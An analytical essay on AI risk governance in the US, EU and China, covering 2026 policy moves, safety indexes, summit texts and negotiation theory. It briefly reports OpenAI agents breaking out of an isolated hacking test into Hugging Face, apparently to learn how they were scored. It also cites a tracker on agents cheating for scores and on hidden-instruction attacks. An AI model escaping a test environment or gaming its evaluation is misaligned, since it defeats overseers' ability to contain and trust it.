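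### What the summer of 2026 changed

By June 2026 hacking had become the main American concern about AI. On 2 June Trump ordered several agencies to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack, in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

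Taking part is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a licensing requirement. The definition is also narrow, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't count.

The arrangements were confidential. On 9 September a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish them.

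In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Policies against spies and criminals don't quite fit a break-in by an American company's own product.

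Trump still didn't want limits on AI. On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", as The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi repeated his call for human control during the visit.

Five days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

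That last promise is about loss of control, though the signatories don't use the term. They also agreed to monitor "alignment", the researchers' word for whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) cites recent break-ins by AI agents as one reason for the growing concern about safety.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It has no common auditor or agreed test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company could pass a test of its own choosing. The signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

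On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Trump's signature on the accord is consistent with his opposition to outside constraints. The accord is based on the assumption that a model may do things its developer never intended, and Trump leaves it to the developer to prevent them. An EU official could agree with him about the danger and still want a regulator to make the final decision.

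The people Trump has put in charge deal mostly with other dangers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The founding memo of the Justice Department's task force, quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), lists foreign states and their agents first among those who might misuse AI, then international criminal organisations, then fraudsters and other lawbreakers.

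### Which risks are left, and which does China share?

| | Ranked first | Dropped or less prominent | Also in Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime | Bias (at the institute); loss of control is less prominent | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control |
| European Union | Threats to rights, health and safety | None | Discrimination, privacy, manipulation, weapons, loss of control |
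| United States | Adversaries with advanced AI, cyberattacks | Misinformation, diversity, climate | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control |

In February 2025, however, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

China names more of the European risks than the current American administration does, at least on paper. Chinese companies have to test for 31 risks, including discrimination and privacy violations. But the European Union also bans social scoring and live facial recognition by the police, which are ways for a state to use AI against its own citizens. TC260's first framework doesn't include that danger among its 26 risks.

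### Present harms or frontier risks?

Rights groups have criticised the frontier framing since Britain introduced it. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, a federation of British unions, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They said the summit had shut out the people AI affects most, such as workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers marked down because of their postcode. They also objected that the companies building frontier models were helping to decide which risks mattered.

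The AI Now Institute raised a different objection in response to the renaming of the British institute. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), it argues that frontier models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, so using them in defence and national security is itself a danger. An institute that works closely with the defence ministry may find it awkward to warn of this danger.

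Many developing countries' problem is too little AI. Much of the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is about missing infrastructure, data and skills. A government in that position seems at first to gain little from a declaration about models that only a few foreign companies can build. It may already have a more ordinary problem, such as imported lending software that performs badly on its citizens because the developers used data from elsewhere.

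Defenders of the frontier agenda say that some harms can't be corrected after they happen. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) also expect today's harms to grow, but argue that governments must prepare for the largest risks before they arrive. They point out that the world took decades to confront climate change. A court can compensate a rejected borrower, but not the victims of a pandemic. An engineered disease would also spread beyond the country that made the model, and poor countries would have the fewest hospital beds.

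Part of the dispute is about whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from more immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran survey experiments on this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Reading about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation.

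The study is reassuring about the public but less so about governments, which have to divide money and staff between risks. The British institute stopped working on discrimination to concentrate on another kind of harm, though other British regulators still deal with discrimination. EU lawmakers covered both kinds of harm in one law.

The break-in at Hugging Face has made it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation, but the complaint about access remains. Better tests in Britain or the United States might spare a poor country a disaster, but they won't give it computing power or trained engineers, which China is offering.

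## How far apart are the two sides, in words and in practice?

China and the Western powers are closer in what they write about AI risks than in what they do about them. Their documents name mostly the same dangers, with different emphasis, and some of their leading scientists have signed the same warnings. They differ more in testing. None of the three Chinese companies in the latest independent comparison had published a safety framework by June 2026, though it also found weak practice in the West.

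### Comparing the texts

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) is an early comparison that consists mostly of quotations. Wasil and Durgin searched Chinese sources for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and looked for similar statements by people who make or advise on policy in the United States. They found scientists at Peking University who expected disaster by default after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and American senators and company heads who feared losing control of AI. The clearest difference was that the Chinese material also treated forbidden political content as a danger.

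Wasil and Durgin chose only statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their selection can't show how common the concern was in either country. The American statements include Senate testimony by Bengio, who is Canadian. But the selection does show that some influential people in China had the same fears as their American colleagues and expressed them in much the same words.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, were more systematic. They read 44 documents line by line, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy each one discusses. Two of the researchers then rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. The team excluded international declarations because it wanted to know what each side tells its audience at home.

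They found strong overlap on the risks from systems that users know too little about and systems that fail in normal use. They rated the overlap moderate on bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons, and weak only on privacy. The two countries agreed less about remedies, with weak overlap on legal liability, what companies must disclose, and controls over data and computing power.

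Dangerous capabilities get a moderate rating, but the two sides approach them differently. CAICT, the Chinese government research institute, tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as "content security", along with gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order addressed how much AI adds to what a weapon-maker could already do with the internet. A tester can check for forbidden content by asking for a recipe and seeing whether the model refuses, but measuring added ability requires comparing people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. A model could pass the first test by refusing the obvious question and still help a weapon-maker a great deal by answering many innocent-looking ones.

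Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure whether different readers would code passages the same way. They collected their documents in April 2024, and much of their American evidence comes from the Biden order that Trump later revoked. Their Chinese evidence is also dated, because TC260 has since written in more detail about weapons and loss of control. China has therefore moved towards the American position of early 2024, while Washington has given up part of it.

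### What Chinese diplomats say at the UN

Chinese diplomats at the UN talk about AI mainly in connection with development and governance. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study from the University of Lodz in Poland, counted which subjects came up together with AI in 794 Chinese speeches from 2024 and 2025. Of the 412 pairings, 40% were with development, 29% with governance and 13% with security.

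Chinese diplomats often talk about development, which makes up about a third of all the coded passages, so its 40% share of the pairings with AI is less remarkable than it looks. Governance makes up only 8% of the passages but 29% of the pairings, while security makes up 23% of the passages but only 13% of the pairings. The comparison is rough because a passage and a pairing aren't the same unit, but it suggests that these diplomats link AI with security less often than one would expect from their other speeches.

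Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło argue that Chinese diplomats' speeches are vague on purpose. The diplomats praise "fairness" and "inclusiveness" without defining them, so many governments can agree and none can hold China to a specific duty. Their speeches also avoid discussing surveillance and the handling of data within China.

The omissions are significant, but the claim about intention is harder to prove, because most governments are vague at the UN and the study has no American or European speeches for comparison. Some of its numbers also need caution, since it reports 196 passages on Western hegemony in the text but 232 in the table.

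### One scale for both sides

Guey and colleagues, whose index appeared earlier, place both sides on a single scale. They calculate a text's orientation by adding its marks for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its marks for rights and safety. Each mark is 0, 0.5 or 1.

The EU's AI Act scores −2.0, the lowest possible. A text can get that score only with 0 for sovereignty, development and openness, and the full 1 point each for rights and safety, which are subtracted. Guey and colleagues also scored development separately, from 0 to 2, by how much a text stresses closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

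| Text or body | Orientation (−2 to +3) | Development (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 2 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | +1.5 | 2 |
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 2 |

The UN bodies get the same top mark for development as WAICO, but subtracting their emphasis on rights and safety puts them in the middle. A text that mentioned none of the five principles would also score 0.

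WAICO's +2.0 is just as ambiguous. It could come from (1 + 1 + 0) − (0 + 0), with no emphasis on safety, or from (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1), with the most emphasis on safety the scale allows. Guey and colleagues print only the totals. If Chinese drafters added a strong passage on loss of control to the 2023 Initiative, its score could fall, just as it would if China had become less interested in development.

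The separate development scores are more useful because nothing is subtracted from them. Of the eight Western-led texts and bodies, six score 0 and none scores 2. Six of the other seven score 2. This supports the complaint that Western governments have left the problem of access to AI to others, but it doesn't show that those governments care more about safety than China does.

Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua, finished their draft in June 2026, a month before governments signed WAICO's founding agreement. They scored the EU on a finished law, but WAICO on Chinese statements about what it would be, and such statements can promise openness to everyone without binding anyone to provide it. They acknowledge this problem and say they haven't formally tested whether other coders would reach the same scores.

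### Scientists

Chinese and Western scientists agree more easily than their governments do. Some of them meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial talks where researchers write joint statements. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks.

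The first statement, from October 2023, came out of a meeting at Ditchley, near Oxford. The scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define red lines and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. In Beijing in 2024, they named some of these red lines, including AI that copies itself without human help and AI that deceives regulators. The signatories that year included Yao, two other prominent Chinese scientists, Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

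A red line with a compulsory shutdown is much firmer than Xi's general call for human control. The statements show that scientists from different countries can agree on these risks in detail. They are weaker evidence of what most Chinese or American researchers think, because the signatories speak only for themselves and a scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to sign.

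The International AI Safety Report is closer to governments. Britain asked Bengio to lead it after the Bletchley summit, to give governments a common account of what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. According to Singer and colleagues, three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee the first edition, published in January 2025. One of them, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the expert advisory panel. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI helped write the report. Their participation made it harder to dismiss the report as a Western document, though it didn't commit the Chinese government to the findings.

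### China's answer to the safety institutes

Several of these scientists also helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which introduced itself in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its representatives call it China's version of an AI safety institute. It mainly represents China in talks with other countries' institutes, and it also advises the Chinese government.

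As of June 2025, CnAISDA was mainly a point of contact for foreigners. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, and it didn't test models itself. Its website seemed to exist only in English. Britain's institute, by contrast, launched with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA may have grown since June 2025.

CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, all members of CnAISDA, test models for content the government dislikes and for dangers that worry Western researchers, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, and Canada, France and India chose a similar structure. CnAISDA also discusses AI that might be hard to control, which France and India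 did not mention when they announced their networks.

The association also words things differently for different readers. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. The English version of the proposals it presented in Paris calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks". The Chinese version names the same risks but calls for early warning without thresholds. Thresholds would be a more demanding commitment, because someone would have to specify in advance what level of danger is unacceptable.

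### What developers publish

The latest independent comparison of companies is the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them from A to F. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and checks by outsiders. A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

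| Company | Based in | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B- | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Britain (American owner) | C+ | C | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | F | D- | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | United States | D- | D | F | F |
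| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

The clearest gap in the scores is between three Western companies and all the others. All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, and none has published a safety framework. But xAI and Mistral score below Z.ai and Alibaba overall. Mistral comes last, although it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

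Z.ai and Alibaba do better on current harms, a category that includes standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Both get a C-, ahead of Meta. That fits the priorities of Chinese regulators, who make companies test what a chatbot says before its release. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation rather than their own efforts. In its recommendations, the institute calls complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks.

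A company graded F for risk assessment may still run tests, because the graders relied mostly on public information. The institute says it is hard to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. Five companies, including Z.ai, filled in its questionnaire. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't.

A Chinese company could fairly say, on transparency, that it reports to its regulator and has no duty to publish, and the institute did brief its graders on Chinese law. But the required bank of test questions doesn't have to cover biological weapons or models that deceive their operators, so a company could satisfy the regulator without looking for either.

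The index also reflects its makers' concerns. One of its six categories is "existential safety", and companies can earn credit for supporting a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A Chinese official designing an index would probably give more weight to illegal content and might well rank Z.ai above Meta. But the institute's criteria are the relevant ones for dangerous capabilities, and the Chinese state itself now names these dangers.

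In both China and the West, AI companies' promises have not reliably predicted what they do. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed a pledge in 2024 to publish a safety framework, and two years later it had none. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the seventeen companies that made the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024. In the West, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if a model came too close to certain dangers. These four had promised more than the Chinese companies, however, and they still publish more.

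The results of tests of how models behave don't divide neatly by country either. In December 2026 the American company Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat to get a good score. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so was one from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Another open Nvidia model did worst against attackers who hid instructions in material that a model had to read. Those attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time.

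Open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Because leading Chinese developers often release open models, part of what looks like a Chinese safety problem may be a problem with open models in general.

### Is China's concern real?

Two readings of China's statements on extreme risks are common. One is that Chinese leaders are worried and want to cooperate. The other is that they mainly want a say in international AI governance and have learned what language helps them get it.

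The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, argues in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) that China's stated concern about AI risks is sincere. Its evidence includes Xi's speech of July 2026 and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2023, before the first AI summit, China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

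MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements, so its list can't show what else Chinese officials say. The list also includes almost no actions. Still, officials at this level rarely improvise, and they have now repeated the point to different audiences for three years.

Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government backs the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. The experts' record supports the first point. Xue Lan, now one of CnAISDA's leading figures, chaired a committee that published ethical norms for China's science ministry in 2021, before Britain had made frontier AI a subject of diplomacy. The norms called for AI to remain under human control. In Shanghai in 2024, Yao gave one of his starkest warnings, that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

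The evidence about the leadership is mixed. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The session is unlikely to have been staged purely for foreigners. But Siddiqui and colleagues report that TC260 added chemical and biological weapons to its safety standard for companies in 2024 and removed them in a later draft. The government may have been worried about these weapons, but not yet enough to make every chatbot company test for them.

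Actions that require some sacrifice would be better evidence of the government's sincerity than more speeches, because a sincere leader and a calculating one would give much the same speech. The government could require tests for weapons and loss-of-control risks before a model's release, and publish the results. It could give CnAISDA a budget and its own testers. The most convincing step would be to stop the release of a popular open model because it was too dangerous. China would lose foreign users and some of the goodwill it earns from free models, which would make little sense if the government only wanted to look responsible.

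The same test applies to the United States. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order was costly for an American company, so the concern was presumably real. But officials used export-control powers and cited national security, which suggests they were worried about who might use the model. They might not have acted as quickly over a model that its own developer couldn't control.

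American companies' support for a pause is also conditional. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or stopping frontier development, but neither has offered to go first. Their support depends on well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can check.

The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders are somewhat worried about extreme risks and more worried about falling behind. The next revision of the binding safety standard could show a change. If TC260 adds biological weapons and deceptive models to the compulsory question bank, Chinese companies will have to spend money on dangers that the diplomats have so far only talked about.

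## How does a disagreement about risks change what can be agreed?

A disagreement about AI risks influences, long before any vote, which subjects governments discuss, which AI systems the agreement covers, which countries take part, who pays, and how the text is worded. Governments can sometimes work around the disagreement by trading one clause for another, and if that fails they can take the subject to a different organisation. But they may also frame the risks to suit their existing interests in chips, markets and military power.

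### From framing to text

Once a government treats something as an AI risk, its diplomats can ask to put it on the agenda. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, discusses export controls in its section on the pressing risks of AI. If other governments also treated export controls as an AI risk, American restrictions on chips would become a subject for AI safety talks. An American diplomat would say these restrictions belong in talks about trade or defence, if anywhere.

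How governments define a risk also affects who a rule covers. A rule about dangers in the model itself applies first to the company that trains it, while a rule about dangerous uses applies first to the organization using it, such as a hospital or employer. Governments often treat military uses separately, and since 2023 they have discussed them at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Separate talks make a civilian agreement easier to reach, but that agreement may leave out systems designed to kill people.

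Membership can depend on the framing too. A group of mostly advanced economies launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and defined it by human rights and their shared democratic values, so a government that joins has already accepted part of the framing. Guey and colleagues see a trade-off. Like-minded governments can write rules more easily, but fewer countries follow them, while an organisation open to any sovereign state reaches more countries but has to set less demanding rules.

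The risk that countries treat as most important determines who bears the burden of an agreement. If the main danger is a frontier model that its developer can't control, a few companies must do more testing. If the main danger is unequal access to AI, rich countries must pay or share technology, which they are reluctant to promise. The title of the UN Secretary-General's report on paying for AI capacity-building begins "Innovative voluntary financing options", and a voluntary scheme obliges nobody to contribute.

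Negotiators can cover remaining differences with vague wording. In 2003 the United States wanted the UN to back its efforts to stop ships carrying weapons of mass destruction. According to Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, China insisted that the Security Council remove all references to "interdictions" from Resolution 1540. The final text calls for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". American officials could read this as support for searching ships, and Chinese officials could deny that it was. Morse and Keohane think the resolution still moved the law closer to what the United States wanted.

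### The same word for different things

Governments may also use the same word with different meanings without noticing. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure this in official texts from 2023 to 2025. They counted which terms appear near "safety", or *anquan* in Chinese, within stretches of 15 words. On their scale, 0 means that two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that they always appear together. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). For *anquan* it was "stability" (0.24).

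Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The EU certifies a product, the United States wants a technical system to work reliably, and China controls a service whose output might disturb public order. They see no way to convert one kind of safety into another, so they think goodwill and technical adjustments can't align the three regulatory systems.

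The numbers only weakly support the conclusion. If the 15-word stretch moves along one word at a time, each use of a word falls into about 15 stretches. "Robustness" falls into exactly 15 in the American texts, so that result may come from a single use. "Stability" falls into 135 in the Chinese texts, or perhaps nine uses. *Anquan* is also a broader word than "safety", so one would expect it to appear near more political words. The laws are better evidence, since the EU certifies products and China makes companies filter chatbots. But these differences don't rule out a narrower agreement, such as one on a common test for whether a model helps people make nerve gas.

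### A worked example

Governments that can't agree on individual clauses can sometimes agree on a package. Sebenius (1983) explains in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding issues to a negotiation can create or widen a "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding or removing issues can also shrink or destroy that zone.

In an invented example, states A and B are negotiating over three clauses. The first requires tests before a model's release, the second gives countries access to AI technology, and the third promises respect for sovereignty. A values these clauses at +4, −2 and −1 respectively, and B values them at −1, +4 and +2. Each state values a package at the sum of its clauses, and either can veto it. Having no agreement is worth 0 to both.

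| Package | Value to A | Value to B | Passes? | Value to A if access is −5 | Passes then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | +4 | −1 | No | +4 | No |
| Access | −2 | +4 | No | −5 | No |
| Sovereignty | −1 | +2 | No | −1 | No |
| Testing and access | +2 | +3 | Yes | −1 | No |
| Testing and sovereignty | +3 | +1 | Yes | +3 | Yes |
| Access and sovereignty | −3 | +6 | No | −6 | No |
| All three | +1 | +5 | Yes | −2 | No |

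Each clause fails alone because one state would lose from it. All three pass together, since A gains 4 − 2 − 1 = +1 and B gains −1 + 4 + 2 = +5. Two of the pairs would also pass, so A and B can still disagree about which package to adopt. A prefers testing and sovereignty, while B prefers all three. *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* argues more generally that scholars who ask only whether states cooperate tend to overlook how they divide the gains.

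Now suppose A comes to see access as a security threat, because B's army could use the technology, and values it at −5. With all other values unchanged, A would now lose more from the full package than it would gain. The only package both would accept is testing plus sovereignty, worth +3 to A and +1 to B. B loses most of what it could have had, and any third country that hoped for access gets nothing.

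A smaller change might have left room for a deal. A would accept the full package as long as it lost no more than 3 points from access. If it lost between 3 and 4 points, A would still accept testing and access if B gave up the sovereignty clause.

The change of framing also leaves A with the package it liked best from the start, so A has a reason to call access a threat even if it doesn't believe that, and B has a reason to doubt the claim. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests that technically capable middle powers could help when great powers can't verify each other's claims. If a third country confirmed that the technology was being used in hospitals and not in weapons programmes, A might return to its old value of −2, and the full package would pass again. Both rivals would first have to trust that country's inspectors and let them in.

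A bargain of this sort exists for nuclear energy. The World Internet Conference points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency combines inspections with technical assistance, and suggests that AI governance could learn from it. But inspectors have no measure of a model's danger comparable to the weight of uranium.

Real negotiators may never do this arithmetic. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor studied how governments made rules about who owns plant genes. They found that trades between issues mattered less than public deadlines and the difficulty of holding up a large negotiation over one small part of it. Governments usually agreed on a broad text that left the dispute for later. In the 1994 trade agreement on intellectual property, for example, they promised to protect plant varieties with patents or with an "effective sui generis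 system", meaning a special system of their own, and to review the compromise after four years.

The host of an AI summit is under similar pressure, with a fixed date and leaders who want something to sign.

### Taking the subject elsewhere

Raustiala and Victor called the rules on plant genes a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with none in charge of the others. AI has one too, made up of summits, UN bodies, clubs of rich countries, standards organisations and now WAICO. When two of them adopt conflicting rules, there is often no agreed way to decide which prevails.

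Governments can use this to choose the forum that suits them, but they can also end up contradicting themselves. The UN biodiversity convention of 1992 and the World Trade Organization (WTO) have broadly the same members. Environment ministries dominated the convention and called for countries to share the profits from plant genes, while trade ministries dominated the WTO and strengthened the property rights of the companies that made those profits. A government could contradict itself on AI in the same way by sending development officials to one meeting and security officials to another.

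Powerful Western states have moved negotiations to forums that suited them better. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patents abroad, but in the UN's intellectual property organisation each country had one vote and developing countries were asking for weaker rules. The United States and its allies moved the issue to the world trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets and threaten to withhold it. Developing countries accepted the 1994 agreement, which was almost identical to a take-it-or-leave-it draft from the trade secretariat.

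Morse and Keohane call this move to another existing forum regime shifting. If no existing forum will do, dissatisfied states can found a new one to challenge the old, which they call competitive regime creation. The process begins when a group of states can't change an organisation from within. If the group has no alternative, nothing changes. If it has one and others believe it will use it, the organisation should normally make the change. A rival organisation becomes possible when someone with a veto blocks the change or when others don't believe the group's threat. Power matters throughout because strong states find alternatives more easily.

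A rival organisation can improve an old one as well as weaken it. Germany, with support from Denmark and Spain, thought the International Energy Agency focused too much on fossil fuels. In January 2009, 75 states signed up to a new agency for renewable energy, despite resistance from the United States and the older agency's staff. Four years later the United States had signed too, and the older agency seemed to have become more positive about renewables.

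It may be premature to call WAICO competitive regime creation, as Guey and colleagues do. Morse and Keohane's definition requires a challenger's rules to conflict with an existing institution's rules or significantly change them. An organisation that only offered training and computing power wouldn't meet that definition.

An outside option can also change the bargain in this invented example. If B could found its own organisation, worth +2 to it, but had to give that up to sign with A, it would refuse the package of testing and sovereignty, which is worth only +1 to it. If A also valued access at −5, no package would be acceptable to both. In practice, most governments can join both organisations, so they rarely face such a stark choice.

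*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) objects that the idea of a regime complex fits only part of AI governance. Standards bodies, laws and company ethics boards do overlap in governing commercial AI. But the paper argues that for AI of strategic importance, rival states are building opposed security systems with incompatible aims rather than managing a common problem. That may be true of an arms race as a whole, but rivals can still share problems within it. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear detonations.

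### Do interests come first?

So far this account has treated the way a country frames AI risks as a cause of its positions, but the framing could also be an excuse for them. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and rivalry, regard AI as a strategic asset. In their view, the United States calls Chinese access to advanced chips dangerous because it wants to stay ahead, and China calls US restrictions on that access unjust because it wants the chips.

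Constructivists reply that a government has to decide what threatens it before it can know its interests, and that it does so through shared ideas and its own institutions. Guo and Zhang draw on a theory from this tradition, securitisation theory, which holds that a subject becomes a security matter when people in authority successfully present it as a threat to survival that calls for extraordinary measures. They argue that the realist explanation fails because the three governments aren't competing over a single thing. That goes too far, since the governments compete for the same chips, whatever each means by AI safety.

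A case supports the realists if a government's language changes while its policy stays the same, or if the language changes only after its material position has. American chip controls are a fair example of the first. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the controls began under Trump in 2020, that Biden's administration expanded them four times, and that Trump's second administration signalled in early 2025 that it would simplify them without ending them. Over the same period, the language moved from Biden's talk of safe and trustworthy AI to Vice President JD Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety". Domestic policy did change with the language, since Trump revoked the reporting duties Biden had placed on American developers, but the new language had much less effect on what China could buy.

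The history of plant genes supports the realists even more strongly. In 1983 developing countries led a UN undertaking that declared all plant genes the common heritage of mankind. Then biotechnology made wild plants look valuable, and many of these countries began to claim the genes as sovereign property. Raustiala and Victor explain the change mainly by the rising value of the genes. But they also found that the rules didn't follow directly from power and interests, because earlier agreements limited what negotiators could write.

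A case would support the constructivists if somebody kept a framing to their own disadvantage, or if a policy change followed a new idea when material interests hadn't changed. The World Health Organization's response to AIDS comes close. It treated the epidemic as a medical problem, although the first head of its AIDS programme wanted more attention to human rights. Morse and Keohane trace this to the organisation's culture and its long experience with infectious diseases. Donors moved their money elsewhere, and in 1996 a new body, UNAIDS, took over the leading role. If officials had cared only about keeping their authority, they would have had good reason to change their approach sooner. But the WHO is an organisation, not a state, and the donors' money decided the outcome.

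The AI dispute hasn't yet produced such a clear test. The realists would look right if Washington lifted its chip controls and Chinese diplomats then lost interest in access for poorer countries. The constructivists would have a good case if either government gave up an advantage to reduce a risk, for instance if Washington accepted foreign testing of American models while those models were still ahead.

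On present evidence, interests explain the dispute over chips better than framings do. Interests explain less of the dispute over loss of control, because a government can't know what it would gain from a testing rule until it has judged how likely loss of control is. In the invented example, A's +4 and B's −1 for testing both depend on such a judgement. A serious accident could make B's value positive even if access to chips stayed the same.

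## What has China signed and declined at the AI summits?

China has endorsed three of the four main summit texts on civilian AI: those from Bletchley Park in 2023, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. It attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul in 2024 but didn't join their statement, which has the most detail on severe risks. At the separate summits on military AI, China endorsed the first text but neither of the next two. All of these texts are political declarations with no legal force, and Chinese officials have said little in public about why China endorsed some and not others.

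### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China, and some of his own party objected. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that Britain should be working with its allies. The timing was also awkward because newspapers had just reported that police had arrested a researcher in Parliament on suspicion of spying for China, though prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. Sunak replied in a speech a week before the summit that "there can be no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

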